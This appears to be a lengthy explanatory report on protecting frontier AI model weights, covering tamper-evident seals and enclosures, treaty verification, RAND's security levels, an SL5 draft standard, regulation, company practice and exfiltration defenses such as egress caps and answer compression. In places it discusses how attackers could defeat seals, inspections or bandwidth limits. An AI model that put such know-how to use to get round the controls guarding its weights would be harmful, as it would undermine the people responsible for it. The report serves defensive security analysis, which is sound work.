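The largest long-running test of seals is the work of the IAEA, the international agency that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and carried out 3,136 inspections and similar on-site checks.

Inspectors seal a container or hatch and may return years later to check whether anyone has opened it, as Wagman explains in *Field verifiable passive seals*. They replace some seals at each inspection and take the old ones to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the originals. The COBRA seal contains a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shone through the rest makes a pattern that would be hard to reproduce. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a new photograph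 on their next visit. The IAEA usually fits a metal seal alongside the COBRA seal.

Cameras make a quick attack on a seal much riskier, because the attacker also has to keep the attack out of the recording. According to the IAEA, its newer cameras sit in tamper-indicating containers, run for long periods on batteries and protect their data with three layers of cryptography. Inspectors also measure the nuclear material, so a country that defeated a seal and removed some plutonium would still have to explain why the container held less than before.

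Inspectors can check for missing accelerators by counting those that remain. This method has no close equivalent for protecting model weights, because copying weights removes nothing.

Seals also suit nuclear containers because the containers can stay shut for years, while racks of accelerators can't. Sealing each accelerator in a cluster of 100,000 would take nearly four times as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Sealing racks of 72 would take only about 1,400 seals, but technicians would break them whenever they made repairs. Each broken seal would then require an honest witness, a replacement and a new entry in the record.

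### From a small module to a rack

Thiergart and colleagues want protection that responds to tampering for the compute cores and accelerator memory, where the weights are unencrypted. An enclosure of this kind would avoid much of the inspection work and keep out interposers if it worked as well around an accelerator as it does around an HSM. But an HSM is small, runs fairly cool and seldom needs repair.

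Heat is the most obvious obstacle. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of an NVIDIA B200 accelerator at up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 can give off about 86 kilowatts from the accelerators alone. Solid resin would trap that heat. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can also hold the cooler, but air or liquid has to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air flow through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled system, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

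Data has to cross the enclosure's boundary, so the system has to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100 accelerator's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting everything that moves to and from its memory about 11%. Both figures are rough, and dedicated circuits could reduce the burden. The estimates give designers a reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure with the chip.

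Repairs are hard to design around because a technician who has to open a sealed enclosure looks just like an attacker. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, though not every fault requires someone to open a server. Owners could avoid opening the enclosure by installing spares inside it. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose between three and four a year, so a rack meant to last three years would need about 11 spares on average. Spares work better where every accelerator connects through central switches than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

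False alarms also multiply with scale. If each enclosure gave one every ten years, the owner of a single HSM would hardly mind, but a cluster of 16,000 separately enclosed accelerators would have more than four a day. Enclosing them in groups of 72 would cut this to about 22 a year, though each alarm would then stop 72 accelerators. A less sensitive alarm would go off less often but would also let an attacker do more without setting it off. This choice is harder for accelerators because they heat up and cool down whenever a job starts or stops, and an HSM treats rapid temperature changes as a possible sign of tampering.

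The damage a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. If the response erases only the keys in one enclosure, the operator can inspect the enclosure, supply new keys and restart training from the last checkpoint, losing some hours of work. But if that enclosure held the only key to the checkpoints, the company would lose the whole run. The company therefore needs to keep a backup key somewhere else and guard it just as well.

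A designer also has to decide how much to put inside one enclosure. If it covers a single chip, an attacker needs advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to develop because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but a single breach exposes every accelerator inside.

Some enclosures don't need a battery. Small variations in manufacturing give each enclosure's conductive mesh slightly different electrical properties, and a circuit can measure these properties and derive a key from them. This source of keys is called a physically unclonable function. A hole in the mesh changes the measurements, so the circuit can't rebuild the key. But generating the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can react in milliseconds, so the method may be too slow to stop an attack on a running machine. A skilled attacker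 may also be able to read the key as it travels through the device's circuits during use.

### Two to ten person-years

Petrie and Aarne want enclosures for a system they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A small processor beside each accelerator would monitor its work and sign statements about it, for example that the accelerator hadn't taken part in a training run above an agreed size. The enclosure would keep the owner from interfering. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their study.

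The flexHEG plan would start with a tamper-evident enclosure that owners could add to existing data centres. The enclosure might combine seals, locks and cameras. The plan also includes rules for repairs and, ideally, an outside team that tries to break in. Adapting existing methods would take an estimated 2 to 10 person-years, with a result ready for use in one to three years. The whole flexHEG programme would cost $10 million to $100 million.

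The estimate covers only a "best-effort" design. Petrie and Aarne note that some of the older methods they would adapt can be broken, citing Johnston's team. They also give a tamper-responding version lower priority in this project because they expect companies to develop one to protect their weights. The low figure therefore applies to the kind of protection that helps least against theft, since evidence found after a theft comes too late to prevent it.

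Thiergart and colleagues are less hopeful about adding protection later. They warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that AI companies have to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed. Petrie and Aarne also expect built-in protection to take years. They estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work until protected accelerators replaced the others in leading AI development.

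### When the owner is the suspect

A company that buys an HSM wants its alarm to work, but a country that has promised not to train a large AI model may want the alarm to fail. The country also owns the building, employs the guards and can work on a machine for months. Johnston, Warner and colleagues warn in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* against treating protection against thieves and the monitoring of a state as the same problem.

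Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's promises. Several of their proposals depend on physical access or tamper protection:

| Measure | What it would show | How ready they consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Possible immediately, if countries allow access |
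| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Groups of chips get only slow links to the outside | They can answer text requests but can't efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| FlexHEG processors in sealed enclosures | What the chips are computing | One version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips |

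They caution that most of the approaches they studied need years of research, and that all need strong political will. Physical inspection, the simplest measure on the list, can often replace missing technology, so it is the most useful in the short term.

Chip counts miss any chip a country never declared. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to track chips from the factory onwards, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They also warn that many small sites could train a model together, so inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

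Cameras could be combined with jointly monitored gates, which have a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They were looking for objects several metres long, but an accelerator fits in a rucksack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search people and parcels as well as lorries. Inspectors at the gates also couldn't tell what the chips inside were computing.

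Random inspection makes large-scale tampering risky. Suppose a country has altered 1% of the accelerators in a cluster of 100,000, and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they miss all the altered ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If they recognise tampering only half the time, the chance rises to about 22%, so Johnston's complaint about poorly trained inspectors matters here too. If the country has altered only ten machines, the inspectors have at most a 3% chance of finding one. Ten machines wouldn't help much with a secret training run, but a single altered machine is enough to steal a model. Imperfect seals may therefore be more useful for checking a treaty than for protecting weights.

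Johnston and Warner doubt that inspectors can trust a sealed device if the inspected country builds, controls and operates it. They were writing about instruments that measure nuclear warheads without revealing secret details. They thought this problem might have no solution, and that the emphasis on secure containers showed a fundamental misunderstanding of the problem. FlexHEG faces the same objection, since a country that helps design the enclosure could build in a subtle weakness. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the designs, checking randomly chosen chips against them, and having three processors from different makers vote on each result. They argue that the system only has to make cheating not worthwhile, and they count on spies and whistleblowers to help.

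Tamper detection doesn't stop a country that no longer minds being caught. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. The monitoring had worked, since everyone knew what had happened, but North Korea went on to restart its reactor and, in 2006, test a nuclear weapon.

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that permanently disable an accelerator when someone tampers with it. Erasing keys wouldn't be enough against a country that holds the chips, because it could load its own software and keep using them. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, or a small amount of reactive material could burn it. A false alarm would then destroy working hardware instead of interrupting a job. Petrie and Aarne also recognise that a state might plant a hidden trigger to sabotage a rival's accelerators. A government would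 face this risk if it installed enclosures in its data centres that a rival had helped to design.

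## Physical security in AI data centres: standards and practice

Tamper-detecting enclosures for whole racks of accelerators are still only designs, so AI companies have to rely on the building and the people who work in it. How secure the building needs to be depends on who might try to get in. RAND's 2024 report sets out five Security Levels, each defined by the most capable attacker a system should be able to stop.

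### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of the building | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary cloud data centres with guards | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Guards, entry for authorised people only, and a log of visitors | Regular training and practice attacks, such as fake phishing emails |
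| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers, and frequent searches | Background checks for everyone, and screening every six months for people with access to weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Guards and digital systems on every route, a separate room, and no phones or laptops nearby | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff |
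| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | More guards, rigorous inspection of devices, and a completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone who enters, and personal protection for people who handle sensitive material |

A company that stores its model weights with a standard cloud provider already meets the data-centre requirements of SL1 and SL2, because the provider supplies guards and restricts entry. But SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders.

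SL3 requires much stricter building security. RAND suggests hourly searches for intruders and monthly searches for unauthorised devices, and testers must try to break in physically. The guards should work for the AI company or a high-end security firm rather than the building's owner, because an owner with many tenants has less reason to worry about any one tenant's servers.

SL4 requires that no individual or pair can reach the weights without further approval, which is stricter than the two-person rule. RAND also rules out any cloud service that doesn't give the company's hardware at least its own room, and suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its requirements for isolating weights.

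RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed. If an attacker had a one-in-four chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating them all would be 1 in 16 at SL3, 1 in 256 at SL4 and 1 in 65,536 at SL5. But a building manager who controls the guards, the badge system and the spare keys could defeat three apparent layers at once, so they would count as only one.

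RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The higher levels are therefore a compromise between experts, and nobody has tested them against real attacks. RAND describes the levels as a guide, not a complete standard, so a company that claims to be "at SL3" hasn't passed any official examination.

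### A visit to an SL5 building

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues explains how to build to the highest security level. It is still at version 0.1, although a copy from the SL5 Task Force lists its latest update as 4 June 2026. The draft is meant to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to, so it starts with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and custom hardware.

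The attacker assumed in the draft has 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public research. Spread over three years, the full $1 billion comes to about $330,000 per person per year. One per cent of it, $10 million, would be an enormous bribe for a repair technician.

The draft lists fences, controls at the building's entrance and controlled areas inside as possible outer layers of physical security, but doesn't require any particular one. This makes sense because some SL5 sites would be offices in cities, where there may be no room for a fence.

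A person entering the data centre first reaches a Black Zone, which has no network path to protected information. The servers are in a Red Zone, a room or group of rooms built to the relevant parts of ICD 705. To get from one zone to the other, the person must pass at least two identity checks in an access vestibule. Phones must be left behind because the draft bans all wireless devices from Red Zones.

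The walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone must form one continuous barrier and block sound well enough that someone outside can't understand loud speech. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and even then they can't open. Pipes, cables and air ducts may not leave a gap that an intruder could use. Avoiding such gaps is harder in a data hall than in the offices and meeting rooms the government wrote its rules for, because racks of accelerators need far more cooling.

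The technician doesn't have SenL-5 clearance, so under the draft's escort and two-person rules, replacing one part takes her and two custodians. The company must also log everything she does.

The accelerators are in a Weight Enclave, a separate part of the network for systems that need direct access to the weights. Their racks are shielded metal cabinets that cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. The accelerators run only software that the company has tested and signed, so someone working on them can't start their own diagnostic program. The draft requires a vestibule at exits as well as entrances.

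The draft also bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones, in a rule about devices for video meetings. It doesn't specify whether the ban covers security cameras. If security cameras are banned, guards lose a way to check on the two custodians, and inspectors lose a recording that could reveal an attack on a seal. A wired camera whose recordings stay inside the Red Zone would be a reasonable exception.

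Each Weight Enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. To move a whole model between sites, a company has to ship it on encrypted drives by road or air. This closes one route for remote theft, but thieves could steal the drives in transit. The encryption protects the model only if the key travels separately and the receiving site can detect swapped drives.

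Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. They also ask whether a company's certification of its own site means much. A government official approves a SCIF, but under the draft the company's chief security officer or site manager would approve a Red Zone. That person would be under pressure to approve a hall full of expensive chips, because the hall earns no revenue until it opens.

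### A building that does less

In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* claimed that operators could build an SL5 facility with existing, proven technology. The two conclusions are compatible because the proposed facility has a much narrower job. It only performs inference, which means running models that are already trained.

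The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A request could enter through one diode and the answer could leave through another, so a hacker would have no ordinary two-way connection to use. RAND also proposes using formal methods to prove mathematically that critical components behave as specified. Such proofs are practical only for simple components, so the designers leave out every feature the facility doesn't need.

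In return for this security, operators accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. These limits support each other. Staff who can't change the software have fewer reasons to enter the hall, and a system with few functions gives an intruder less to exploit. But the limits would be hard for a company that updates its models every few months and serves millions of customers. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

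The SL5 draft is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company needs to train new models and run experiments constantly, which RAND's inference facility couldn't do. RAND's facility also protects only the copy of the model inside it, so the developer would still have to protect the original at the training site.

RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. The claim that the technology is ready remains an engineering judgement until someone builds a prototype and has skilled testers attack it.

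### What the rules cover and who has to follow them

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, implements that call, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the machines, software, storage and networks. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project.

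NIST's draft divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The zones group machines by function and, unlike the Red Zones in the SL5 draft, are not physically enclosed. A company could therefore follow all of NIST's advice and still leave the data hall unlocked. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and the final version will be voluntary for private companies.

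The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting an established set of controls until a standard designed for AI data centres exists. The SL5 draft already does this by adding instructions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This approach suits companies that already use the catalogue, but they also inherit rules that officials wrote for rooms where people keep documents and hold conversations.

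The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate" in terms of walls, locks or guards. The more detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies to limit physical access to those who need it and to check regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

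An earlier draft of the code required security of at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version instead lets each company set its own security goal, as long as the goal covers insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. According to METR (2025), a US organisation that evaluates AI models, the code also commits companies to a state-of-the-art safety framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. That standard is hard to apply to AI data halls because the industry hasn't agreed on best practice for them.

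Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Those that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

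California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. Companies have a reason to keep these descriptions vague, because the law sets no minimum for physical security and a company that breaks a precise promise can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

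| Document | What it requires of the building | What it leaves out | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's five levels | Guards and checkpoints that increase with each level | Sabotage, and what governments should do | None |
| SL5 draft | Hardened rooms, vestibules, two-person presence and shielded racks | Measures that companies can add quickly, and those aimed only at misaligned AI | None, and companies certify themselves |
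| RAND's inference data centre | Restricted physical access | Training and most commercial services | None |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Nothing specific | The perimeter, the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff | None over private companies |
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection of physical infrastructure | Exact requirements for walls, locks and guards | Fines |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | Any minimum level of security | Penalties for breaking published promises |

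RAND has outlined ways to give security standards more force. The government could impose them on developers of high-risk models, or make them a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with more help from the government. A condition on federal sales would be easier to introduce than a general law, because a government can set terms for what it buys, but a company could avoid it by giving up those sales.

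### What the companies say they do

Anthropic gave one of the more detailed public accounts of AI security in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its report covers threat models, perimeters and access controls, monitoring and audits. The ASL-3 standard includes physical security in the perimeter, along with encryption and limits on who can access the model weights. Anthropic also said that two people had to approve access to the weights. But it didn't publish floor plans, guard numbers or the results of attempted break-ins, so outsiders can't check how well its buildings would resist intruders.

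Google owns many of its data centres and has described six layers of security that run from the edge of the property to the room where staff destroy old drives. It says less than 1% of its employees ever enter one of its data centres. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale and recommends security in line with SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for certain future capabilities and don't show what level Google has reached.

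In May 2024, OpenAI called for better physical security in AI data centres, including two-person rules, constant monitoring and bans on carrying storage devices in or out. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had strengthened security at its data centres and introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms in its offices. In August 2025, xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models. Neither company published evidence that would let outsiders test these claims.

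Anthropic and OpenAI have both commissioned SOC 2 reports, in which independent accountants examine a company's security controls. But when a company rents its servers, its auditors usually leave out the data centre and rely on a separate audit of the provider. That audit may confirm that the doors have badge readers and that someone reviews the access list, but it doesn't test whether a state could bribe a technician. Customers normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read the audit report.

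*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, though no public audit confirms this. The article also mentions reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. The incident suggests that a company's suppliers can undo some of its controls, but it doesn't show that anyone entered a data hall or copied weights.

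Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the acknowledgements of the SL5 draft. That shows interest, but Thiergart and colleagues state that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in it. No AI company has publicly committed to building a Red Zone.

A company has good reasons to keep some security details secret. A published guard schedule, for example, would help burglars. The company could still let independent testers try to break in, and publish how many attempts succeeded without revealing the methods or the location. RAND includes physical break-in tests at Security Level 3 (SL3), so a company that claims that level should have results to report.

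### Who holds the keys

Many AI companies run their models in data centres they do not own. In colocation, several companies rent space in one data centre and bring their own servers. The landlord provides the power, cooling and guards and controls the outer doors, while each tenant locks its own cage or room. In a cloud service, the provider usually owns the servers as well, so the AI company may never see the machines that run its model.

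Some sites involve a longer chain of companies. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe builds the data halls, Oracle rents and runs them, and OpenAI uses the computers. OpenAI can write security requirements into its contract with Oracle, but other companies employ most of the people who control entry. If a guard lets in an unauthorized person, OpenAI may find out only when one of those companies reports it.

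A tenant can recover some control by renting a whole room, fitting its own locks and alarms, and hiring its own guards for the inner door. It can also ask for the right to inspect the site and to be notified before any of the landlord's staff enter. The landlord will still want emergency access, because a fire or a coolant leak in one room can damage the whole building. The tenant could keep the emergency key in a sealed box with an alarm, so that the landlord could enter quickly but not without the tenant knowing.

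These arrangements work better against careless guards than against a dishonest landlord. The landlord controls the walls, the ceiling space and the cables outside the room, and can study them for years. A separate room also doesn't help if the landlord's engineers can stop the model by turning off the cooling. An AI company that builds its own data centre controls all of this, but it then has to learn to run a large industrial site, and its first guards and engineers may be less competent than an experienced operator's.

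A data centre's physical security depends on the country as well as the landlord. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A government can order a landlord to open a door and forbid it to tell the tenant. OpenAI and its partners are building a large site in Abu Dhabi, where the state and companies close to it have much more influence over a building than any American tenant. The safest course in such a place is to run only models whose theft the company could tolerate.

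### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

These problems led to a public dispute in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had promised strong protection against several kinds of attackers, including corporate espionage teams. At the time, it ran its models in Amazon's and Google's data centres and had just announced a deal with Microsoft.

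Habryka reasoned that a model can't be more secure than the data centres that house it. An espionage team inside one of the companies that run them could get help from the people who control the doors, employ the technicians and manage the servers. Encryption wouldn't reliably stop such a team, because trusted execution environments aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Google also develops models that compete with Anthropic's, so at least one of these companies has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's weights. Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised protection against a group it probably couldn't stop, though he didn't claim that anyone had stolen the weights.

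Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and hadn't made exceptions for its partners. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard for rented data centres, but it doesn't explain how the protections would stop the building's owner.

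Anthropic's best defence is that the standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. A cloud technician with permission to open the servers arguably fits that definition. Large cloud providers also have strong reasons not to steal from customers, because if they were caught, they would lose business and their managers could go to prison.

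The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a landlord's employees count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic may well have met its standard, but the standard doesn't cover many of the people best placed to steal a model from a rented hall. If they don't, Anthropic needs to show how it would stop an organised team that has the keys to the building. The public evidence on hardware attacks makes it hard to believe that Anthropic could do this without additional measures, such as its own guards or locked cages that the provider can't open unnoticed.

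Habryka argues persuasively that the protection is weak, but less conclusively that Anthropic broke a promise. Without naming its partners, Anthropic could settle more of the question by stating whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders, and by letting an independent tester report whether those employees can reach a running server without Anthropic's knowledge.

### What a stronger building costs

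Strong buildings take time to construct, and AI companies want to open data centres quickly. xAI got its first large cluster in Memphis running in 122 days by converting an old factory. In 2025, Meta began putting some of its AI hardware in large tents because they were quicker to put up than ordinary buildings. An intruder could cut through the tent fabric in seconds, so fences, guards and cages would have to delay them instead.

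Delaying installation is expensive because the chips lose value quickly. If a company has $4 billion of hardware ready to install and expects it to last five years, each day of delay costs about $2.2 million in lost value, and six months costs about $400 million. A company can avoid much of this loss by designing the hardened rooms before it orders the chips. Adding the rooms later would mean emptying a working hall or letting builders work beside running servers.

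The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an attack. An operator who suspects that someone has planted a device in a hall should stop the machines and search every rack, but a false alarm could cost millions. Dividing the hall into separate rooms would let the operator search one while the others keep running.

Security also slows research. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give researchers full access to the weights, so RAND considers them unsuitable even for SL3. The SL5 draft bans interactive programming inside Weight Enclaves, so researchers would have to test and sign each program before running it there, rather than changing the code as they see results. They also couldn't work from home, because every office with access to the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone.

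Some of RAND's experts argued that a company can't secure its model weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a limit was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggests a compromise in which most researchers use restricted software that makes the weights hard to copy, while a small group keeps fuller access. This would leave most everyday work unaffected, but people who study a model's internal workings for signs of danger could lose the tools they need most.

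AI companies often start using the first halls on a site while builders are still working on the rest, which makes access harder to control. In Abilene, the first halls were running in 2025 while several thousand workers were still building others. With so many people on site, an intruder dressed as a builder is hard to spot. Subcontractors also hire and replace workers quickly, which leaves little time for the checks that the SL5 draft requires.

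Escorting thousands of builders isn't realistic, so the operator has to keep them away from the running halls. The construction area needs its own gate and a solid barrier between it and those halls, and the two can't share corridors or cable tunnels. Inspectors can search each finished hall before any model weights arrive, but they may miss something inside the closed walls, so they also need to watch the construction.

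A secure building can be compromised during construction, as the United States learned when it built a new embassy in Moscow. Soviet workers made concrete parts away from the site, where American inspectors couldn't watch them. By 1985, the Americans had found listening devices throughout the structure and stopped work. They eventually removed the top two floors and had American workers replace them with four secure ones, using materials brought from the United States. The building opened in 2000, about two decades after construction began.

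## What a locked building does not stop

Even if nobody ever enters a data hall without permission, a model's weights can still leave over the network, and the model can do harm over the same connection while it stays in the building. The owner usually can't disconnect the network, because most models serve remote users.

### Routes that need no door

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The *New York Times* reported a year later that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. IAPS notes that the company chose not to tell the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone. Guards could not have seen this theft. Such ideas are also harder to keep in one place than model weights because, as RAND points out, they exist in code, documents and people's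 heads, and can leak through a conversation or a screen that others can see.

A paying customer can misuse a model without stealing anything. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Stopping such customers takes filters, monitoring and identity checks. Customers can also collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them, so Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets that need protection.

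Hackers who take over the servers remotely could run the model for themselves without copying its weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes this as much less bad than theft but still a serious problem. The owner may eventually notice and shut the hackers out, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model indefinitely.

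Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, describes most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders as completely open and unprotected. A developer who regrets a release can take down the download page, but copies already downloaded keep working. Open models also limit how long a lock on a closed model can prevent misuse, because a criminal has no need to steal the closed model once an open one can do the same things.

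### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The time a thief needs to send a terabyte (8 trillion bits) is its size divided by the speed of the outgoing connection. The last column below assumes the owner's monitoring team has a 1% chance of noticing the transfer each day.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1 TB | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Over 99.9% |
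| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 39% |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 1 in 11,000 |

Even poor monitoring becomes effective if the theft takes long enough. After two and a half years, the model may also be so outdated that it is hardly worth having.

A cap on outgoing data works even if nobody recognises the attack. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a single wire that can carry 100 GB a day out of a machine. Even someone with complete control of the machine can't send more than that. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for hardware that limits the outgoing data rate of each Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold even if every other defence fails.

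The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. The owner should also allow for compression, since *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days.

A cap on network traffic does little good if people can carry the weights out on drives. A person who takes ten minutes to carry a 1 TB drive from the rack to the street moves data at about 13 gigabits a second, faster than any connection in the table. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) observes that weights have to leave either physically or through the internet connection, so with perfect physical security, only the connection would need defending. The SL5 draft therefore controls both routes, allowing transfers above the cap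 only on encrypted drives.

Greenblatt imagines a stricter version, a building with a single entrance where equipment goes in but never comes out. Guards search and scan staff as they leave, and people inside work in groups of five whose members watch one another. He gave about a 25% chance that a cap could, at little expense, force thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. He says he isn't a security expert, so these figures are informed guesses.

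At least one company, Anthropic, has tried this. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights and can block suspicious traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an undetected theft would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

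The *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* author suggests in a comment that a cap on outgoing data could help even if a hostile state seized the building, but calls the idea speculative. The cap would give the owner some time to recover the machines, provided they sat in enclosures that destroyed the accelerators when opened. Without such enclosures, soldiers could bypass the cap by connecting a drive.

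### Making the answers smaller

The owner can't cap outgoing data below what customers need to receive. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that comes to 600 GB, so a connection just large enough for those words could carry a terabyte in 40 hours. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and soon be noticed, but one who used a tenth of it could still take a terabyte in about 17 days.

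Greenblatt therefore proposed compressing the answers before sending them. The powerful model would run in an inner data centre, and copies of a weaker model, whose loss the company could accept, would run both there and in an outer one. A good language model can often predict the next word of a text. If both sites make the same predictions, the inner one can use very short codes for the words the weak model expects and longer codes for the others. The outer site then decodes the answer and sends it to the customer.

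In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's answers can be compressed. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. The team asked a model to rewrite its answer concisely and then compressed the result, which reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. At that rate, the 600 GB a day in the example becomes 18 GB, and a thief who used the entire connection would need 56 days to steal a terabyte.

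They also tried a method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the secure site drafts an answer, then asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions. The large model's replies total only ten bits. With this method, the small model solved 23 to 72% of the problems on easier tests that it had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38%.

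The ten bits explain only part of the improvement, though. In another test, the small model answered its own questions, which gave it more time to work but no outside help. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% this way, compared with 23% when the large model answered. On competition mathematics, it recovered 11% alone and 7% with the large model's answers. The concise rewriting therefore looks like the more dependable way to lower a cap.

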